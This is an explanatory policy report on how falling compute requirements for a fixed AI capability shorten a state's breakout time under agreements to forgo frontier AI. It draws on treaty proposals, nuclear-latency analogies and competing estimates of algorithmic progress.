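# The falling cost of matching a fixed AI capability, and how it weakens a state's promise to forgo frontier AI

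## What a state keeps when it gives up frontier AI

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given date. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build it by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some researchers fear that much more capable systems would escape human control or upset the balance between military powers. They have proposed renunciations, in which states promise not to develop AI beyond an agreed level.

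A state that gives up frontier AI still has running data centres, skilled engineers and access to published research. While honouring its promise, it therefore keeps a latent option, meaning the ability to develop the AI it has renounced. This option grows even if the state does nothing, because better algorithms, cheaper chips, freely downloadable models and more capable coding tools all make any given level of AI easier to reach. A promise that would take years to break on the day of signing may therefore later take only months.

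Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a set size, supervises medium-sized ones and restricts research into better training methods. People could keep using existing models. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would stay legal, and so would AI chips, provided that any large group of them is kept in a facility open to inspectors. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a pause with an end date. According to the economist Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two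 countries would pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume it in 2040.

No agreement to forgo frontier AI is in force. A summit in Washington in September 2026 produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for further talks, but "no major breakthroughs", according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither step limits what anyone may develop, so nobody has observed a latent option growing under a real treaty. The evidence consists of trends that researchers measured while the industry was developing AI at full speed, the texts of proposals, and models such as Gan's, which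 uses assumed national payoffs.

### How developers make AI, and how to measure the work

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting them, all through simple arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations performed each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum per second without a break, they would need about 750 years to do as many.

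Scher and colleagues estimate that the whole training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single A100 chip running at full speed would need about 400 years to do that much computation. Developers finish in weeks by using thousands of chips at once.

In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually takes around 1% of the compute used in pre-training, which is one more day on the same chips after 100 days of pre-training. They also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The 1% figure is out of date for reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step and get much more of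 their ability in post-training.

Inference means running a trained model. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training. An ordinary laptop can run a small model, but not a frontier one.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware needed to match the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so each cost roughly as much as a new car. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate that a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which is about the average draw of 8,000 American homes.

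### What stays behind

Chips are the most visible part of the latent option. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known firms, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A treaty would bring many chips under inspection, but this would not make them harmless, because a chip that runs existing models can usually help train new ones too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss chips that could only run models, not train them. They expect such chips to take at least two years to develop and test, and they doubt that the restriction would stop a capable state from using them for training.

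A stricter treaty could require states to destroy their chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let states keep the chips so that people can go on using today's models, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to catch a state that uses its chips for forbidden work. Much of the latent option therefore remains because the treaty preserves AI's present benefits.

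The rest is harder to control. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. A treaty can forbid these people to work on certain subjects, and inspectors can check compliance through interviews and whistleblower schemes, but the researchers will keep their knowledge. Libraries and private disks will still hold published methods and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot confirm that every copy of a file is gone.

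### Breakout time

The idea of a retained option comes from nuclear policy. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) distinguish two ways a state can have one. Nuclear latency is the unplanned build-up of relevant abilities through peaceful programmes, while hedging is a deliberate effort to be able to build a bomb later. The two can look the same from outside for a long time. A state can also leave the option unused for decades. Japan has had much of the necessary technology since the 1970s and could probably make nuclear weapons within months, yet Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of active plans to do so. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that analysts had predicted in the 1960s never appeared, and pointed to the many states that reversed course, held back or hedged.

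Other governments cannot count on that, so they ask how long the remaining work would take. In AI, breakout time runs from a state's decision to break the agreement until it has the capability it gave up. It covers gathering the chips, preparing the data and software, and both stages of training. Nuclear analysts usually measure only up to an earlier step. For Iran, they measured the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that the state would still have to turn the uranium into metal, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile.

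Breakout time matters more to the other parties than present intentions, because intentions are hard to read and a new government can reverse them quickly. A rival needs time to notice, decide and act. If a breakout takes two years and inspectors discover it after six months, the others have eighteen months left. If it takes four months, the same inspectors discover it two months after it is complete, even if the state was sincere when it signed. The response window is the time in which other parties can still act usefully after a secret breakout begins. Gan models how this window shrinks during a pause that both sides obey, while the visible gap between them stays the same.

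Governments have applied this measure to Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that, for at least ten years, it would have needed a year or more to produce the material for one weapon. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019, after the United States had left the deal. By May 2025, US military intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week". A public US assessment from the same year stated that Iran was not building a weapon, but the United States and Israel still bombed its nuclear facilities that June. Breakout time was not their only concern.

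Before the strikes, State Department officials estimated that returning to the deal's original limits would no longer have kept Iran a full year away from enough enriched uranium for a bomb, because Iran had learned from running more advanced centrifuges. This is a closer parallel to AI, although Iran gained that knowledge by breaking the limits, while a state that renounces AI can gain the equivalent by reading other people's papers.

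The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the quantity needed, which is fixed for a given bomb design but falls over time for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a first bomb, and better centrifuges do not change how much uranium a given design needs. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capabilities, but whatever that scale is today, it will be smaller next year. Even for nuclear weapons, Levite and Dalton stress that breakout time depends heavily on the scenario, with a secret effort probably taking longer than an open one. An estimate for AI needs at least as much care, because it depends on assumptions about both the target capability and the route to it.

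### Why agreements limit inputs

A treaty could in principle limit capability directly, but inspectors can test a model only once it exists. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and that an outside party such as the data centre's owner can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Waiting for test results would also be risky. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control inference as well as training, which calls for much more intrusive inspection.

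Chips are also practical to inspect because they are expensive physical objects that come from very few places. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Most proposals therefore combine chip tracking with a training-compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run is banned, licensed or monitored.

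Both limits only approximate what the parties care about, and the approximation gets worse as a given capability takes less compute to reach. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. If training a model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, training an equally capable one took only about 1,000 in 2024 (1,111 at exactly that rate). The power needed also fell, from about 10 megawatts to about 1. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts and might miss smaller ones, so within two years the training could move from a building that is hard to hide to one that looks like many others. At the same rate, the requirement would fall from 10,000 chips to 16 in just under six years, and 16 is the largest group that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves outside monitored facilities. It is uncertain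 whether the rate would hold that long, particularly under a treaty that restricts research.

Heim and Koessler are less troubled by the drift. They describe it as gradual, expect regulators to update their thresholds, and want compute to serve only as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. Scher and Thiergart also describe a performance effect, in which whoever has the most compute can use the same better methods and stay ahead. A regulator who wants to monitor each year's strongest models can tolerate the drift, because those models will still come from the largest data centres. A renunciation is more exposed because it names a fixed level of capability, which ever smaller groups of chips can reach, however far ahead the largest ones have moved.

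### Three causes of the falling requirement

Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given result. The threefold yearly fall in the H100 example comes from better algorithms, so it would happen even if chips stayed the same.

Better hardware makes each FLOP cheaper without changing how many a training run needs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times more computing each year, a much slower gain than the one from algorithms. The two gains multiply, so by these estimates the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls nearly fourfold a year. A threshold written in FLOP doesn't account for the hardware gain, even though cheaper computing lets more states afford the run.

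Released models and spreading know-how let a state skip steps in developing AI. A state that downloads an open-weight model starts from pre-training that someone else paid for, and a good coding assistant can do the work of some of the engineers it lacks. This cause overlaps with the first, algorithmic progress, because a published training method is also know-how for the state that reads about it. Anyone who adds up the causes has to avoid counting such a method twice.

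The causes also differ in speed and in what a treaty can do about them. New chips take more than a year to replace a large part of the existing stock, and inspectors can track them from the factory. A better algorithm can go straight into the next training run, and a treaty can delay it only by restricting the research behind it. Scher and Thiergart add that such research is intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early, in which case the models a treaty leaves in use could help lower the cost of breaking it.

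## How fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

The threefold yearly fall in the H100 example matches the best-known measurement, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. Researchers who studied newer models mostly found a faster fall, about sixfold to sixtyfold a year. A training run that occupies 10,000 chips today would need about 370 of the same chips in three years if the requirement fell threefold a year, but only 10 if it fell tenfold.

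### What the rate measures

Suppose a developer needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that reaches a certain test score, and a better method brings this down to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

compute-efficiency gain = FLOP with the old method ÷ FLOP with the new method = 4

The better method can be a new algorithm or better training data. Gains from successive improvements multiply, so researchers express the total as a yearly factor, g. A capability that takes F₀ FLOP today takes

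F(t) = F₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. If the gain of 4 took two years to build up, g is 2. Some authors give the halving time instead, which is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months. That comes to 7.6 months at 3× a year, 3.6 months at 10× and 2 months at 60×.

Catch-up progress is the value of g for capabilities that some model has already reached. Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes it from frontier progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Frontier progress is how much more capable the best models become when methods improve but compute stays the same. Measuring it requires guessing how models that nobody built would perform, such as a huge model trained with 2012 methods. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only the release dates, test scores and training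 compute of real models.

The two rates can differ a lot because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and can train on text generated by the leader's model. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes an extreme case, distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Matching the larger model this way takes much less compute, but distillation doesn't help anyone surpass it.

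So if someone has already reached the capability a state renounced, whether before the agreement or outside it, the compute that state would need to build it falls at the rate of catch-up progress. If nobody has, there is no finished model to imitate, and the slower kind of progress is probably the better guide.

### Separating methods from compute with an equation

The standard estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, predicting a model's performance from its size, training data and date. They attributed any improvement that size and data did not explain to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7× reduction a year (range 1.8× to 6.3×),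 which most people round to 3×. The study measured only pre-training, and its newest models are now three years old.

Other publications repeat this figure in ways that can make it look better supported than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by governments, puts the improvement at roughly 2–6× a year and cites a 2024 study. That is almost exactly the interval above, so it is presumably the same measurement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, counts three independent sources that agree on 3× to 4×. One is again the halving every eight months. Another is a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third derives 3× from falling prices for running models, which is a different quantity. (In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall in the price of AI at 13× a year.)

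Equations of this kind cannot easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, because developers used more compute and better methods every year. The 2024 study also treated all laboratories as equally good at any given date, an assumption that Ho, its lead author, now calls clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation attributes to compute improvements that came from the methods. If weak laboratories make up for poor methods with more compute, the error is reversed. According to Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill showed that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study's, or substantially faster, and Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but it had little effect on the numbers. A recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate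 of 3× but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

Laboratories seem to differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA has just released the first Nemotron 3.5 model* (2026) compares NVIDIA's new small model with Alibaba's similar Qwen3.6 35B A3B. Both use between 3 and 4 billion parameters at a time, but NVIDIA's scored 24 on Artificial Analysis' index and Alibaba's scored 32. Different amounts of training data may explain part of that gap.

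*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption, but first had to solve another problem. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, usually become too easy within a year or two, so no single one can track progress for long. The paper therefore uses 1,324 test results to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

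They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures how good the methods are. To find k, the researchers compared larger and smaller models within a single family. The developer had trained these with the same methods, so differences in skill between laboratories do not affect the estimate. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and each with four models. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. One year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

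The estimate is sensitive to k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods have to explain most of the improvement, so the estimated rate is high. The estimate was 5× a year using the LLaMA family, 4× using LLaMA 2, and 20× using LLaMA 3.1. The researchers distrusted the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1× to 50×. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×. These estimates also assume that the gain from better methods is the same for small and large training runs, which may be wrong for algorithms whose benefit depends on scale.

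### Following the cheapest model to reach a score

The alternative is to measure the fall directly, without an equation linking compute to capability. A researcher picks a score, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute falls across those models. Ho, Denain and colleagues did this in an appendix and found a median fall of about 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×. They considered this method less reliable than their main one.

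Scher's main method was to fit a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date at every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. Scher took the compute figures from Epoch AI's database, correcting some entries, and used models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

| Score reached | First and last model on the line | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
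|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February 2025 – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
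| 50 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 2 | 6× |

Thirty-one models reached a score of 30, and five of them set a new low for training compute, the first on 24 December 2024 and the last on 10 September 2025. The line through these five falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 16.6. This yearly figure extrapolates from only 260 days of data, over which the line falls by a factor of about 7. The slope at this score is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model gives a yearly factor between 14 and 26.

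The score of 45 shows how the method fails. The line for that score begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The difference came from the two companies' efficiency rather than from a week of progress, but the line converts it into a rate of 30,000× a year. Ho mentions a worse case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million×, a year.

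Scher calculated a median of 16× across the rows and a weighted average of 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The average is taken over the slopes and gives no weight to scores of 50 and above. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the rows for scores of 45 and 25. Leaving out the 45 row, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the average to about 25×, and leaving out both rows lowers it to about 17×. The median is therefore the better summary of this table, because the 60× in the title depends on a few steep lines.

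As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models by hand. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter (one the model uses at each step) per token (a word or part of one). Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion active parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so it took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ with a generous allowance for post-training. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the tests with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh of the higher estimate. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as much text during testing. Before the post-training that taught it to reason this way, the two models were about equally capable.

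### The dispute over Scher's figures

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, at first thought that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving the result. Both have a reputation for using more compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but found it notable that removing only two models lowered the average from 57× to 44×.

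Shah also argued that the method is too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. Among models with the most reliable compute figures, single rows ranged from 1.15× to 19,400× a year, and including the least reliable figures produced a row of 26,500 trillion×. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but pointed out that even the low results were mostly above 3×, and that the old 3× estimate covered only pre-training. Shah also thinks 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

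Scher and Shah disagreed more about what the scores mean. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models' scores can improve more than their ability to do real work. Scher conceded both points. Shah added that newer models have also been trained to reason. Scher counted that as ordinary progress, but Shah replied that it shifts some of the compute from training to running the model, which a measure of training compute doesn't include.

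Gaps in the data also bias the lines, in different directions. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models trained with less compute had certainly passed the lowest of these before it. Those lines therefore start too high and fall too steeply. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it is missing because Scher had no good estimate of its compute. Since the method always picks the model with the lowest compute, a database error that understates a model's compute directly affects the trend. Before Scher corrected such errors, the result was around 200×.

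Scher's personal estimate, which takes other studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×. Ho surveyed the same literature two months later and estimated 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×, for all training compute including post-training. Ho warned that he might give a different number on another day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists four later pieces, but none contains a new measurement of this rate.

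Ho's survey also includes lower estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got 3× a year from a statistical model in 2025, with a range from 2× to 40×. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts that improvement to between 2× and 5× a year. Both estimates probably understate the total because post-training is hard to account for. Developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses, and reasoning training alone may have brought a one-off gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics tests.

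### How much comes from data and imitation

Ho finds the high rates puzzling. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it would have to be about a million times more efficient, and the two models' designs are not different enough to explain that.

Better data is one likely explanation. Early developers trained on raw web pages, while today's developers filter their text heavily, mix it carefully and add large amounts of text that other models wrote for training. They also pay billions of dollars for data and practice tasks. Ho thinks the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case that data accounts for most of the gain. The 2024 study's breakdown also supports this, but Ho considers it weak evidence because small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed the result.

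Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it imitated and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models so that they could relate each model's ability to its own training run. Scher thinks this is wrong for catch-up progress, since later developers will learn from existing models.

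Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on whether the renouncing state has access to a model with the capability it gave up. If it does, Scher's approach fits, and only the student's compute counts. A state without such a model would have to train the teacher too, or do without one, and its compute requirement would fall more slowly. Distillation can't explain all of the progress, however. Some of the studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress, and in the Rosetta Stone paper, including them made little difference.

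### A forecast and what became of it

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher expected that one year later the least compute needed to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah forecast about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of almost 13×, with an 80% range from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Shah also expected the index to exaggerate the underlying progress.

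Nobody can settle the forecast exactly as written, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 50 or below on version 4.0 of the index, compared with 73 before. On 4 September 2026, less than four weeks before the forecast was due, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced another version with harder tasks and more private questions.

The next best check is to find cheaper models that match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the new tests. One candidate is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, five months after the DeepSeek model. It scores 37.1 according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* (2026), while Design for Online's *DeepSeek* gives 32.9 for the DeepSeek model. Both pages reprint figures from Artificial Analysis, apparently from the same version of its index. On Epoch AI's separate Capabilities Index, the DeepSeek model ties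 at 144 with the version of Qwen that Alibaba runs as a service, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The best model now scores 173 on that index, so this capability is far behind the frontier.

Epoch AI lists no training compute for the Alibaba model, but the rule of thumb gives a rough estimate. The model has about 3 billion active parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports training a model of similar size on 25 trillion tokens. With that much data, Alibaba's pre-training would have taken about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of DeepSeek's. If Alibaba instead used as much compute as it did for the model's predecessor in Scher's comparison, it used about a fifth of DeepSeek's. Either figure falls within Shah's range, seven months before the deadline. Had the requirement fallen only threefold in the whole year, the model needing the least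 compute would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Alibaba would have had to train on some 70 trillion tokens to use that much.

This makes 3× look too slow for catch-up progress as these indexes measure it, but it is weaker evidence about equal ability in general. DeepSeek's model does at least as well as Alibaba's on all four tests that both of Epoch AI's pages report. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, DeepSeek's model ended with $1,034 and Alibaba's with $463. Alibaba may also have distilled its model from a larger one, which the estimate would not account for.

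Small models have improved further since then, but they can still take a lot of compute to train. In August 2026 Simon Willison, a software developer, noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. If it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, as its name suggests, training it on 25 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed, so Qwen's score mainly shows how much capability improved within a year at roughly the same training compute.

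### What range to calculate with

Tadepalli observes that published estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses the full range from 3× to 60×. For estimates of breakout time, 10× a year is a reasonable central value. It is Ho's best guess, lies between the Rosetta Stone paper's 6× and Scher's median of 16×, and is consistent with the limited evidence from the failed forecast test. Ho's range of 2× to 50× fairly reflects the uncertainty. The older estimate of 3× remains useful when considering a state that has to rely on better pre-training alone, without a stronger model to learn from.

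| Fall per year | Halving time | What a run of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP shrinks to in one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²³ |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 3.8 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²² |
| 50× | 2.1 months | 7.6 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

The trend lines behind the higher rates mostly cover less than a year, and they follow whichever developer was most efficient at the time. A state without that developer's methods would lag behind them. The highest rates also cannot last. If the compute needed fell 50× a year, then after three years anyone could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a single A100 chip in about a day, which is hard to believe. The top of the range therefore suits calculations over one year, but not over the life of a treaty.

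## Whether the fall continues when training is capped

Researchers measured all of these rates while developers were training larger models every year. An agreement that caps training would end that growth, and the compute needed for a fixed capability might then fall more slowly. Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so they would save less under a cap. Researchers also need compute for their experiments and may discover less without it.

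### Methods that save more in larger runs

A scale-dependent algorithm gives a larger compute-efficiency gain in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay on what such methods mean for AI policy, gives the example of an algorithm that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Analysts usually quote an efficiency gain as one number, as if it were the same for runs of every size.

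The reason lies in how models improve with compute. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Loss has a floor that no amount of training can get below. Above the floor it falls with training compute F roughly as

loss − floor = a ÷ F^α

where a is a constant and α measures how quickly extra compute helps. To find the gain from a new method, set its loss equal to that of the old one and compare the compute each needs:

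gain = constant × F^(α_new ÷ α_old − 1)

F is the compute used with the new method. The gain is the same at any amount of compute if both methods have the same α, but if α is 25% larger for the new method, the gain grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for methods that behave this way. They compared the two main designs of recent language models. The LSTM, which was standard before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced it and is used in today's models, lets each word draw directly on all the words before it. The researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all tiny by current standards, and measured the compute each design needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM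 needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4. Extending the two curves to the size of training run common in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

Most improvements to the Transformer since 2017 did not behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer by replacing four modern components with older versions. It needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, and the two improved with scale at nearly the same rate. Replacing the components one at a time had suggested it would need 3.55 times as much. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Adding up separately measured improvements therefore exaggerates progress.

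Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent improvement, a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most extra compute into model size. Two years later DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from small experiments. Following it wastes little compute in a small run but a growing share as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gave a 3.7× gain for a typical large run of 2023, assuming that developers had followed the old advice, which is unclear for many models.

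### Progress with and without growing compute

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that methods had become 21,400× more efficient than the LSTM by 2025, if one follows the growing size of notable training runs. Forethought reports that the same analysis gives a gain of only 155× if every run stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, the larger gain means that the required compute halved about every 7 months (3.5× per year), and the smaller one about every 13 months (1.9× per year). Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the invention of the Transformer, and without it the halving time would be far longer.

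The revised version lowers these totals, cutting the gain for 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×. The new figure is the product of 352× from the Transformer, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6× from everything else. The first two depend on scale and, measured logarithmically, make up 88% of the gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20×. The revision leaves the main finding in place, but it shows that these estimates can change substantially.

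The finding also depends on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the 2023 estimate is for runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundred thousand times larger. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a very large error in the estimate. The paper's sensitivity checks give totals from 485× to 35,860×, and in the widest case from 17× to 2.16 million×. Engineers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

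Later evidence on another design, the mixture-of-experts model, suggests that the paper may understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. Such a model is divided into many parts and saves compute by using only a few of them for each word. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× gain from this design, a figure from earlier literature. Forethought cites two other papers that found larger gains, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and one of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates disagree badly, since the smaller run shows the larger gain, but in both papers the gain keeps growing with compute.

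The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the run. Suppose a developer trains the same modern mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute. Although the design never changes, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer if its gain over the Transformer is a constant 2×. For a state that has renounced AI, the useful baseline is the best method available when the agreement begins. That method already includes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so this advantage cannot make the renounced capability any cheaper.

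This weakens the older estimate of 3× a year more than it weakens the higher rates for catch-up progress. The 3× figure comes from an equation in which a better method helps runs of every size equally. Scher's lines compare real models that reached the same score, so growth in the largest runs can't inflate them in the same way. But they depend on large runs indirectly, through distillation. Under a cap, existing large models could still serve as teachers, but no better ones would appear. Epoch AI's Anson Ho adds that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

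### How much compute researchers use

A cap would also slow progress if inventing new methods took a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much it has taken. Barnett works at MIRI and co-authored its draft agreement. The study lists 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

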